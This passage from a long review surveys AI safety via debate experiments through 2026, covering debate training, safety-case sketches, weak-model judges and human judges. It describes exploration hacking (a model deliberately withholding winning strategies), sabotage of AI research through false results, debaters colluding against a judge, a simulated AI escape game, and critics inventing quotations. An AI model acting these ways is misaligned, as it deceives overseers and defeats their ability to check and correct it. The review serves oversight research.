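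Kenton and colleagues accept this. They compare Bob to a lawyer who argues one side as strongly as possible, and they keep only Alice's solution once training ends. Irving and colleagues had hoped that both players would tell the truth in a stable game. The 2026 version requires only that Bob's attacks do more damage to wrong solutions than to right ones. If he could talk the judge out of both equally well, training would not reward Alice for being right.

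A separate test suggests that the judge limits what Bob can achieve. Bob learned to classify fixed solutions reasonably well when the experimenters rewarded him for correct classifications, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from or that the judge rarely changed its verdict.

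### Did self-play settle down?

Irving and colleagues had feared cycles in which honest debaters forget how to expose lies and then lose to a new liar. A steady win rate would not rule out such cycles, since both debaters could be changing at the same speed.

Kenton and colleagues therefore took saved versions of Alice from one run, with Bob limited to 100 words, and matched each with versions of Bob from slightly earlier and later in training. Later versions of Alice won more often against the same Bob until about 40% of the way through training, while later versions of Bob did better against the same Alice until about 25%. After those points, neither improved consistently, and no clear cycles appeared. Alice's accuracy on new problems levelled off at about the same time as her play.

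This is the best evidence so far that self-play in debate can be stable, but it has gaps. The test matched each player only with opponents from within 5% of the training run, so it could miss a slow cycle in which an old trick starts working again much later. The cycle feared in 2018 is also less likely in this game, because Bob's reward always comes from attacking and he has no incentive to stop practising. The researchers also had to cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's to keep two-player training stable. Because of this, and because half of each batch went to training Bob, debate needed more training steps to reach its peak.

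It is also unclear whether Bob has to learn at all. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this in 2026 without training any weights. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 problems in coding, visual puzzles and formal proofs, and 50 critiques of every solution. The researchers then imitated training by selecting the solutions that did best with a weaker judge, or the critiques that hurt the solutions most. On the coding problems, selecting solutions without any critique increased wins but lowered accuracy, much like the DeepMind baseline. Adding an ordinary critique corrected this, but selecting the most damaging critiques instead made no significant difference.

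Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from preliminary runs in which a critic that did not learn gave results similar to or worse than the baseline's. The two findings may be compatible, because Arcadia Alignment only chose among existing solutions. A model in training can learn a trick on one problem and reuse it on the next, and a fixed critic cannot adapt to it. Arcadia Alignment also says that its selection may have been too mild to show the benefit of a better critic.

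### A weaker judge and players told to mislead

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. Bob exploited this by inventing quotations, falsely claiming that Alice had misread the problem and writing in capital letters. Debate still did better than the baseline. Letting Alice reply to Bob raised her accuracy further, almost to its level under the ordinary judge, where a reply made no difference.

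Replies had added little in debates about stories, so this is one of the few signs that further rounds can help. It is less clear how they help, because Alice's replies were also full of capital letters and accusations.

In another test, Alice's prompt told her to give wrong answers. She obeyed at first, and sometimes revealed the instruction, for instance by writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". By the end of training, she ignored the prompt and reached about the same peak accuracy as usual, with or without debate. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test, and have not tried it with a model that has learned through training to mislead.

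### What a developer would have to show

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, sketched one in 2025 for a system trained by debate. They imagine an AI company using a somewhat superhuman model to do its AI research. The model works in a data centre with no outside connection, perhaps for 12 hours at a time, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The danger is that the model sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results.

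The sketch makes four claims:

1. Training has made the system good at the debate game.
2. A system that plays the game well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. That fraction stays small while the system is in use.
4. The company can tolerate that many errors.

Showing that rewards have stopped rising is not enough to support the first claim. A model might deliberately avoid a winning strategy so that training never reinforces it, which researchers call *exploration hacking*. For instance, it might withhold a counterargument to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues therefore require *exploration guarantees*, meaning evidence that the model is not passing up large rewards. One idea is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further. If her reward hardly drops, she was probably not holding back. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to get a robust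 guarantee.

The second claim is that a debate gives nearly the same answer as a much larger process, in which people would judge every branch of every possible argument. This requires a protocol that obfuscated arguments cannot defeat, and the sketch relies on prover-estimator debate for this. It also requires that people, and the model that imitates their verdicts, make few systematic errors, because debaters can learn to exploit them. Random errors should cancel out over training.

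To support the third claim, the company keeps training the model while using it. Every answer and action is debated, and the company regularly updates the model with the results. A model that behaved well only during training would gain little by changing its behavior once in use, because it is still being trained.

The fourth claim limits where a company can use the system. If a single decision can do at most ρ damage, and the system makes *k* decisions between updates, then ρ × *k* must be small compared with what is at stake. If an agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and 0.1% are bad, it averages one bad action per run, so sabotage that takes twenty would succeed only if the errors clustered. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much harm as possible. They reset the data centre so that errors cannot build up from one run to the next, and they accept a paper only if it passes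 several separate debates. None of this works if one bad action can cause a disaster.

### Which claims researchers have tested

| Claim | Evidence by 2026 |
|---|---|
| The system is good at the game | Debaters won more often with training, and in one study their play levelled off. There is no exploration guarantee. |
| Good play means few wrong answers | Training helped with stories and competition mathematics. The proofs for prover-estimator debate depend on conditions that may not hold. |
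| The error rate stays low in use | Neither training study tested it. |
| The company can tolerate the errors | An argument about one hypothetical company, with no trial. |

The results for the first two claims are still far from what the sketch requires. At best, Alice still got about a quarter of new mathematics problems wrong under debate. Many of these were probably honest mistakes, but they all count as errors because the sketch defines honesty as giving correct answers. Her performance also levelled off in a game whose word limit may have kept Bob from using his strongest critiques.

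In early experiments relevant to exploration, Brown, Kirch and colleagues gave small models a habit of answering badly on certain topics and found that weaker judges or longer debates slowed its removal. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou describe what they call the first full trial of prover-estimator debate with language models and reinforcement learning. They present it as a study of misaligned incentives, although they had matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

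Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone could make a strong case from their sketch with current techniques. The sketch became the basis for the alignment part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda. They ask for better protocols and exploration guarantees, and for experiments on whether training reliably reaches an equilibrium, whether obfuscated arguments appear in practice, and which systematic errors people make as judges. They also want to know how much honest answers would help a developer, since an agent could write a paper in which every statement is true and still mislead readers through what it chose to include.

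## 2025–2026: When debate helps a weaker model judge

Using a weak judge's verdicts as rewards makes sense only if debate improves those verdicts. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found little or no improvement over a judge working alone when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Elasky and colleagues tested this setting again in May 2026 with more capable models that they did not train. Debate helped the judge in three of five model pairs and made no measurable difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections.

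### A solution, a critic and a verdict

Elasky and colleagues chose problems whose solutions a program can check. The code tasks were 976 programming-contest problems from CodeContests+, where a solution is right if it passes hidden tests. The logic tasks were 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle gives examples of a rule that turns one coloured grid into another, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid and get every square right.

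A debate has four steps:

1. The proposer writes a solution.
2. The critic, a copy of the same model, reads the solution and decides whether it is right. The critic cannot change sides later.
3. The two exchange speeches for two rounds, writing at the same time in each round.
4. The judge, a weaker model, reads everything and decides whether the solution is right.

The critic can agree with the proposer, so neither has to defend a claim it considers false. The baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends the same solution without a critic.

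Consultancy tends to make judges approve more solutions, whether right or wrong, and accuracy can hide this. Elasky and colleagues therefore used *macro-F1*, which gives right and wrong solutions equal weight. For right solutions, the F1 score is

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*),

where *TP* and *FN* are again the numbers of right solutions the judge approves and rejects, and *FP* is the number of wrong ones it approves. The score for wrong solutions uses the same formula with approval and rejection swapped, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Suppose two judges each see 70 right solutions and 30 wrong ones:

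| | Judge who approves everything | Judge who looks for mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions approved | 70 of 70 | 50 of 70 |
| Wrong solutions rejected | 0 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| F1 for right solutions | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| F1 for wrong solutions | 0 | 0.57 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.41 | 0.67 |

Macro-F1 can also mislead because it favors judges that balance approvals and rejections. If half the solutions are right, a judge that decides by coin toss scores 0.50, while one that approves 90% of them at random scores 0.40, even though neither can tell right solutions from wrong ones. A higher macro-F1 may therefore mean only that the judge approves less often.

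### Three pairs that gained and two that did not

| Task | Debater (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | 14.0 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | 14.0 points |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | 15.7 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | 1.4 points (not significant) |
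| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 points (not significant) |

In the three pairs that gained, judges' false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while their false negative rate stayed about the same. The judges had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just stricter, and this is the improvement that matters most for training.

Claude Opus 4.5 instead rejected too many correct solutions when it saw only the solution. Adding the critic's opening statement raised its approval of correct solutions by 33 points.

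The gain for the larger Qwen pair depended partly on the judge's instructions. At first, these told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through a test of its own, which led it to reject many right solutions in consultancy. Elasky and colleagues repeated the judging with simpler instructions, and also with Qwen3.5-122B as the judge:

| Judge | Instructions | Macro-F1, consultancy | Macro-F1, debate | Gain |
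|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 points (not significant) |

They consider 7.3 points the more reliable estimate for this pair. The gains on the logic puzzles might also shrink with simpler instructions, but they did not test this.

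The score with debate barely changed across the four versions, while the score with consultancy rose whenever the judge improved. Debate seems to raise a judge only to about the critic's level. In all three pairs that gained, judges who had read the critic's statement scored within 3 points of the critic's own macro-F1.

### A better critic and a judge who checks

Two of the five judges gained nothing from the debaters, even though every debater was better at checking solutions than at producing them, as models often are. The debaters solved 60–74% of the problems but were right 76–91% of the time when checking solutions.

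In the three pairs that gained, the critic was clearly better at classifying solutions than the judge was when the judge saw only the problem and the solution. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better. The judge's ability to solve the problems did not explain the results. Gemini 3 Flash solved one in eight puzzles and gained 14 points, while gpt-oss-20B solved well over half of its problems and gained almost nothing.

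The judges also differed in how often they did their own checking, which Elasky and colleagues measured in samples of correct verdicts. In the three pairs that gained, the judge had done so in at least 88% of cases in both consultancy and debate. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, and the smaller Qwen judge's rate fell from 67% to 53%. Once there was a critic, these judges often just summarised what each side had claimed. Their macro-F1 did not fall, perhaps because the critic was about as reliable as they were.

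*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes an example of each kind. In the first, the task was to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. A node's subtree is the node itself and everything below it. The sum is smallest when every other node is attached directly to the root, which gives *n* for the root and 1 for each of the others, or 2*n* − 1 in total. The proposer's program checked only whether *s* was less than *n*. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample cases and approved the program. With a critic, which pointed out the true minimum and gave a failing case, the judge worked out the minimum for itself, tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, found that the sum had to be at least 5, and rejected the program.

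In the other example, the program worked for every *n* from 1 upwards but failed for *n* = 0, and the critic pointed this out. The gpt-oss judge wrote a table of checks that included a special case for *n* = 0, which the program didn't have. It then confidently dismissed the critic's correct objection, which it could have tested by following a few lines of code.

In 2018, Irving and colleagues thought biases might put a judge below the threshold for debate. The gpt-oss judge fell short for a simpler reason, which was that it didn't check. Elasky and colleagues also describe a capability threshold, because only their three most capable pairs gained from debate.

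Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so we can't tell from the experiment which mattered more or whether one alone would be enough. The experiment could also have missed gains of up to about 3 to 5 points in those pairs. Still, a developer could test both conditions on a small set of problems with known answers before relying on debate.

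A critic trained to win might lie, which is the reason to use a judge rather than ask the critic directly, even if the judge ends up only about as accurate. The critics Elasky and colleagues used had no such training and were free to agree, and they mostly erred by approving wrong solutions rather than inventing flaws. In Google DeepMind's mathematics experiment, by contrast, the critic learned to object to nearly everything. The results of Elasky and colleagues therefore show that some weak judges can use mostly honest criticism, but not that they can resist a critic trying to mislead them.

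### One objection was enough

In the pairs that gained from debate, removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference to how well judges did. Judges who read only the solution and the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as judges who read full debates 94–99% of the time. Elasky and colleagues suggest a procedure for labelling answers that takes less compute: generate a solution, have an independent critic check it once, and give the judge the solution and the critique.

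The critic did more than add text. In preliminary runs on the code problems, a second consultant that defended its own solution did not significantly help the larger Qwen judge and made the smaller one worse. Neither consultant examined the other's solution. Two consultants had been more useful in the story experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, where they defended opposite answers to the same question.

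Further turns of debate help only when the judge cannot settle the first objection, though proponents expected the back-and-forth to be what made debate work. In a programming problem, the objection can be an input on which the program fails. A judge who traces the program on that input sees the wrong output and needs no further argument.

Replies had also added little to debates about stories. These experiments don't show whether longer arguments would need replies, but they give no evidence that current models can use a long exchange well, an ability the theory relies on.

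Replies could also matter in training even if they don't change the verdicts of untrained models. For example, a critic has less reason to make a spurious objection if the proposer can expose it. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether training would teach models to use later rounds or whether researchers should train critics to write a single statement instead.

### When the answer key is wrong

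Elasky and colleagues eventually want to use debate for research plans, experiments and long tasks carried out by AI agents, where no program can check the answer. They tested it on code and puzzles because they could check the judge's verdicts there, and they do not know whether the results will carry over to those other tasks.

Even programming tests can be an unreliable way to score judges. In earlier experiments with BigCodeBench, another set of coding problems, debate appeared to make judges much too lenient, with a false positive rate of 90% after a debate and 30% when they saw only the solution. Elasky and colleagues traced this to faulty problems, and an automated review flagged 57% of the 1,140 tasks. One task asked for a series of dates that included both the first and last day. For 1 to 10 January that makes ten dates, but the test accepted only nine. Both debaters wrote programs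 that produced ten, so when the judge approved them, this was counted as an error.

In pilot debates on mathematics, models sometimes reached the right final answer through steps that made no sense, so a critic could be right about a bad step while the answer key marked the solution as correct. Elasky and colleagues saw the same problem on recently published olympiad problems, so memorised answers probably weren't the explanation. They now plan to grade individual steps using a marking scheme. Google DeepMind's training experiment also graded only final answers, so its accuracy figures don't measure whether the reasoning was sound.

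### A wider gap between judge and debaters

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how the chance of successful oversight changes as the overseen model becomes stronger. They had language models of varying ability play debate and three other games: the party game Mafia, a search for backdoors hidden in code, and a simulation in which an AI tries to escape from the company that built it. In each game, one side plays the overseer (the judge, in debate) and the other tries to defeat it.

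Each model received two Elo ratings per game, one for each role. Engels and colleagues compared these with its general rating *g* on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two replies is better. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is able to play at all, then rise in a straight line, then level off when extra ability no longer helps. On the rising part,

game rating = *E*₁ + α(*g* − *g*₁),

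where *E*₁ is the rating of a model that cannot yet play properly, *g*₁ is the general rating at which improvement begins, and α is the number of points gained in the game per point of general ability.

In debates about common misconceptions, judges' ratings rose with their general ability, while debaters' ratings stayed flat. A more capable debater argues better for both sides, so the improvements can cancel out. The results were similar for stories and logic problems, but on a set of yes-or-no questions neither judges' nor debaters' ratings rose much. Engels and colleagues find the overall pattern promising, since a judge specialised in oversight might remain effective against extremely persuasive debaters. But their ratings come from debates alone, so the better judges may have done well because they already knew more of the answers, as happened when Elasky and colleagues switched to a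 more capable judge.

Engels and colleagues also estimated what would happen if a trusted model oversaw a somewhat stronger one, which then oversaw a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed. If two steps each succeed 80% of the time, for instance, the chain succeeds 64% of the time. For an overall gap of 400 Elo points, at which the stronger player should win about 91% of head-to-head contests, they estimated the best achievable success rates:

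| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoors in code | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% |

Debate's estimate is less than two percentage points better than guessing. It looks far higher than the estimates for the other games because a judge who tosses a coin in a debate is right 50% of the time, whereas an overseer who plays the other games at random almost never wins. The estimate also comes from extending the fitted lines, since nobody ran such a chain. Engels and colleagues add that their version of debate assumes the debaters really oppose each other, and that advanced systems might work together to deceive the judge. Another paper on debate's limits is Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues' *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (2026).

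### Arguing for what a model already believes

When debaters are assigned sides, at least one may have to defend an answer it does not believe. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes a debater less convincing. They started with 300 questions that have no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas. To find out what each of four models believed, they asked it every question five times, then asked again with the question reworded. They kept the 145 questions on which all four models gave consistent answers, and had the models debate these with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

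All four models had higher Elo ratings when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues see this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, if lying means defending something one believes to be false. However, when they asked a GPT-5 model to compare individual arguments without telling it what the writer believed, it generally rated the arguments against the writer's view as clearer and more relevant.

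The judge's opinions may explain part of the advantage. Across repeated debates on the same question, the judge picked the same side about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing. If the judge tends to share the debaters' moral views, a debater who believes its own case is usually also defending the side the judge already prefers. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the debater's beliefs from that of the judge's, but Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's beliefs probably played a substantial role.

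If the effect is real and extends to factual questions, the result of an assigned debate will depend on how often the debaters know the answer. Suppose both debaters are copies of one model, and the one arguing for the answer the model believes wins 75% of the time. If the model's belief is correct on 80% of questions, the judge will be right 65% of the time (0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 25%). If it is correct on only 40%, the judge's accuracy falls to 45%, which is worse than chance. Debate could therefore appear to work on questions the debaters can answer and fail on harder ones, even with the same judge and rules.

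Letting debaters choose their side does not fully solve this. Carro and colleagues described to models a judge whose values conflicted with their own, then asked each model which side it wanted to defend. The models often switched to the side this judge would like, but rarely switched when they were not given the description. So in an open debate, a debater may choose the side it thinks will persuade the judge rather than the side it believes.

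The experiment also confirmed a concern from 2018 about speaking order. When debaters took turns, the judge favoured the second speaker by a clear margin in five of the six pairings. Elasky and colleagues avoided this by having both sides write at the same time.

### Models that may change their minds

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested a cooperative alternative to debate. They gave two different models graduate-level and expert-level questions and kept 620 on which the models disagreed and one was right. In the collaborative version, the models looked for the specific point behind their disagreement, exchanged evidence about it and could adopt each other's answer. They stopped when they agreed or after five turns. In the debate version, each model had to defend its original answer. A much weaker model then gave the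 final answer.

| How the answer was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 49.2% |
| Judge after reading two separate consultants | 57.0% |
| Judge after collaboration | 62.1% |
| Always taking the stronger model's original answer | 64.6% |

Collaboration did better than debate in 10 of 12 combinations of models and question sets, significantly so in eight. But the judge's accuracy depended almost entirely on whether the two models had settled on the right answer, because they agreed in at least 96% of cases and the judge accepted their answer in 605 of the 607 cases examined. The models did slightly worse together than the stronger one did alone, although in practice an overseer might not know which model is stronger.

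Jiang and colleagues compared three levels of judge for one pair of models. Collaboration beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judge, but debate was about 3 to 4 points better with the two stronger judges. The stronger judges could apparently learn something from the debaters' disagreement, like the judges who checked objections in Elasky and colleagues' experiment.

Cooperation also removes the opponent that would gain by exposing a lie. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and they argue that debate would be similarly vulnerable to a fundamentally dishonest model. They also warn of "agreement traps", in which both models settle on a wrong answer. A judge that accepts nearly every agreement is unlikely to notice them.

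## 2025–2026: How well people judge AI debates

In 2018, Irving and colleagues did not know whether people are good enough judges for debate to work. The human judges in Khan and colleagues' 2024 experiment did well, but they were a selected group, and the questions were about invented stories on which nobody had an opinion. In two later experiments, the judges already had beliefs about the subject, and debate made them more accurate. In a third, debaters used rhetoric meant to exploit people's biases, and it moved verdicts towards whichever side used it.

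### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, screened 650 people and chose 34 with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether claims about the disease were true. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks. Someone who strongly believes in masks could easily misjudge that claim.

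Each judge gave a first answer and a confidence rating, then followed three rounds of debate between two copies of GPT-4o, which argued for opposite answers and cited sources. The judge could question either debater before answering again. In other sessions, the judge questioned a single consultant that argued for an assigned answer. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
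|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. Mainstream judges were 15 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, mainly because they did badly with a consultant. When their first answer was right and the consultant argued against it, they abandoned it about 60% of the time, compared with 39% for sceptics. Among sceptics, debate's lead over consultancy was under five points and could be due to chance. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant either.

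Judges' confidence followed a similar pattern in Rahman and colleagues' study. After debate, it moved about 15 points towards the right answer among both sceptics and mainstream judges. After consultancy, it moved 7 points towards the right answer among sceptics, which was not significant, and nearly 13 points away from it among mainstream judges.

They also calculated the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability and the truth. Lower is better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate, slightly better than always saying 50%, and 0.335 after consultancy, which is much worse.

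This was a fairly mild test of belief bias. The two groups were about equally accurate before they heard any arguments, so their general views about COVID-19 apparently had little effect on how well they judged these claims. Judges' confidence in their first answer mattered more. Those who were wrong but less than 40% sure switched to the right answer in 62% of debates, compared with 33% for those who were wrong and more than 70% sure.

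### False beliefs about technology

For their 2026 experiment on beliefs, Carro and colleagues wrote 100 questions on ten subjects, including quantum computers, nuclear fusion and images of black holes. They designed the questions so that people with a mistaken general view would tend to get them wrong. For example, someone who thinks nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably also think that the United States only funded research into supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s, when in fact it banned such flights.

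The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and each had three turns of up to 100 words. Every judge read one debate and answered the same question before and after reading. Other people questioned a single consultant instead.

| | People | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, judges with the true general view | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, judges with the false general view | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
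| Debate, all | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy, all | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

After a debate, 19 people changed from the wrong answer to the right one and four changed in the other direction. After a consultancy, 16 changed to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Average confidence still rose more after a consultancy, from 57 to 73 out of 100, than after a debate, from 58 to 68.

The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but final accuracy was only 57.6%, which with 92 people could be no better than guessing. The debate group also happened to start ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. The nine-point difference between the two groups' final scores could easily be chance with so few people.

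Combining judges' answers raised accuracy further. Carro and colleagues formed groups of three people who had read the same debate, and the majority answer was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving confident judges more weight raised accuracy after the debate to 65.3%. When other judges discussed the question with one another for a few minutes after a debate, their accuracy stayed at about 63%.

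Judges' confidence also helped identify which verdicts to trust. In a larger pool of judges who had read debates, 61% were right overall, compared with 74% of those who were at least 75% sure. An overseer could therefore act on the confident verdicts and set the other questions aside.

### Rhetoric in detective stories

The debaters in these two experiments tried to persuade, but the experimenters did not tell them to exploit particular biases. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, did. They took four detective stories with known culprits and had one language model accuse the culprit while another accused an innocent suspect. Both had to stick to facts from the story, which the judges had not read. For each story, the researchers produced one ordinary debate and 16 versions in which one side used one of four styles:

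- **Anchoring:** the debater keeps returning to a fact from the opening and measures everything else against it.
- **Fallacies:** the debater uses a faulty form of argument, such as pretending that there are only two possible explanations.
- **Jargon:** the debater describes ordinary evidence in legal or technical language.
- **Verbosity:** the debater makes a longer argument with an additional reason.

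The side accusing the culprit used the style in half of these versions, and its opponent used it in the other half. This separates the effect of the style from the effect of being right. Each of 369 people read one of the 68 debates and chose a suspect.

People chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when that speaker used one of the styles, and 49.7% of the time when the opponent did. The average shift towards the side using the style was half of this difference, or 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for individual styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but only about 75 people saw each style, and none of the four effects was statistically significant by itself.

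Liu and colleagues' estimate of 8.6 points is for rhetoric that had already swayed at least one language model. Before showing the debates to people, they had six models judge them. They kept a version only if at least one model moved towards the side using the style, compared with the ordinary debate, and no model moved away from that side. If a version failed, they generated another. Jargon or repetition in general may therefore have less effect.

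This filter could also favour a version that happened to argue the case better. To rule this out, Liu and colleagues would have needed debates rewritten in an ordinary style and selected by the same filter. The verbose versions are especially hard to interpret because they included extra facts, which might reasonably persuade a judge.

The selected arguments may be more relevant to debate training than typical ones, though, because training against a model judge also favors whatever sways that judge. Here, people were swayed in the same direction as the models.

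Even in the ordinary debates, the judges found the culprit only about half the time, which was a more basic problem than rhetoric. Among those who explained their choice, accuracy ranged from 72% for one story to 29% for another. In a story about a stolen necklace, the culprit wore pointed heels that left marks in the carpet. Of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence, 29 chose correctly, compared with only 4 of the other 16. Many of those who chose incorrectly reasoned that a colonel with large coat pockets had the best opportunity to hide the necklace.

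Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order, but they never reversed the order within a story, so the two stories in which the true accusation came first may have been easier. In Carro and colleagues' 2025 debates about moral dilemmas, the model judge favoured the second speaker.

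Judges who recognise the rhetoric may be less swayed by it. The 30% who correctly identified which side used a rhetorical style chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. However, they answered this question after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. Neither debating experience nor familiarity with detective stories helped. Judges who gave their confidence one of the top two ratings were right less than half the time, so trusting confident judges, which worked for questions about technology, would have failed here.

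### Persuasion without an opponent

In 2018, Irving and colleagues worried that training AI systems to convince people might be dangerous once the systems were better at it than any person. In text conversations, models have now reached that level without debate training. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), language models and people tried to change strangers' opinions on British political issues. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could earn prizes of up to £1,000.

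The debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the models moved them 4.6 points more. Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them and studied what it would have said in their place. This reduced the models' lead but didn't eliminate it. Models also beat professional fundraisers at persuading people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity, raising the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the fundraisers.

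The advantage disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to the debaters' message length and writing speed. Its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Groups of human and AI persuaders that made more claims changed more minds, and the number of accurate claims predicted success less well than the total number. People were also bad at noticing false claims. Their sense that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

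These conversations had no opponent and concerned political opinions rather than questions with a correct answer, so they don't test debate. They give some support to the 2018 idea of keeping statements short, and Google DeepMind's mathematics experiment also needed a word limit. But a short statement can still be false, and if judges don't notice, the opponent has to point it out. A test of debate would have to measure how well an opponent can do this against such persuasive models.

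When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the models' effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading would not help in debate training, because the judge's verdict is used as a reward immediately.

### Models in place of human judges

Irving and colleagues planned to train a model to stand in for human judges, but many later experimenters simply asked an existing model to judge. Carro and colleagues gave several models the same debates about technology that people had read:

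| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% (not significant) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% (not significant) |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% (not significant) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% (not significant) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate clearly helped only one of these models, and it made the smallest one much worse. But the five larger models were far more accurate than people both before and after debate. They had probably learned the relevant facts in training, so the debaters had little to teach them. This makes the comparison a poor guide to how well debate works for its intended use, on questions whose answers the judge doesn't know.

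Carro and colleagues tried to remove this advantage by instructing the models to hold a true or false general view, as the human judges did. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50% to 60% and GPT-4o's from 54% to 61%, but made no significant difference to the other three large models. The instructions told each model to answer from its assigned point of view, but also to change its mind if given strong enough reasons. A model that kept its wrong answer may only have been following the instruction to answer from that point of view.

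Using more model judges did not reliably help. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, a copy that alone had the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while one that alone had the wrong answer gave it up 18% of the time. Discussion did improve panels of seven judges that mixed different models and personas, from 58% to 64%.

The results with COVID-19 claims were more favourable to model judges. GPT-4o judged 69.8% of debates correctly, almost the same as people. When Rahman and colleagues gave it personas based on the human judges' backgrounds and beliefs, its accuracy rose to 77.3%, or 78.5% if the debaters also knew the persona. The judge was the same model as the debaters, so this doesn't show that a weaker model could judge debates between stronger ones.

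Under the 2018 plan, a substitute for human judges was supposed to give the verdicts people would give, which are not always the accurate ones. Without a persona, GPT-4o agreed with the human judge 67.9% of the time. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time and make unrelated mistakes would agree about 58% of the time, so GPT-4o was only a moderately good predictor of human verdicts. Training it on human verdicts, as Arnesen and colleagues did with their judge, might improve its predictions. If developers instead use a model because it is more accurate than people, people no longer decide which arguments earn a reward.

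### Is there a threshold?

In Irving and Askell's threshold model, debate makes good judges better and bad judges worse. Some models behaved this way when assigned a belief. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91% to 93% after debate when it was assigned the true general view, and fell from 13% to 8% when it was assigned the false one. GPT-5.2 also improved with the true view, but fell from 17% to 6% with the false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved with both.

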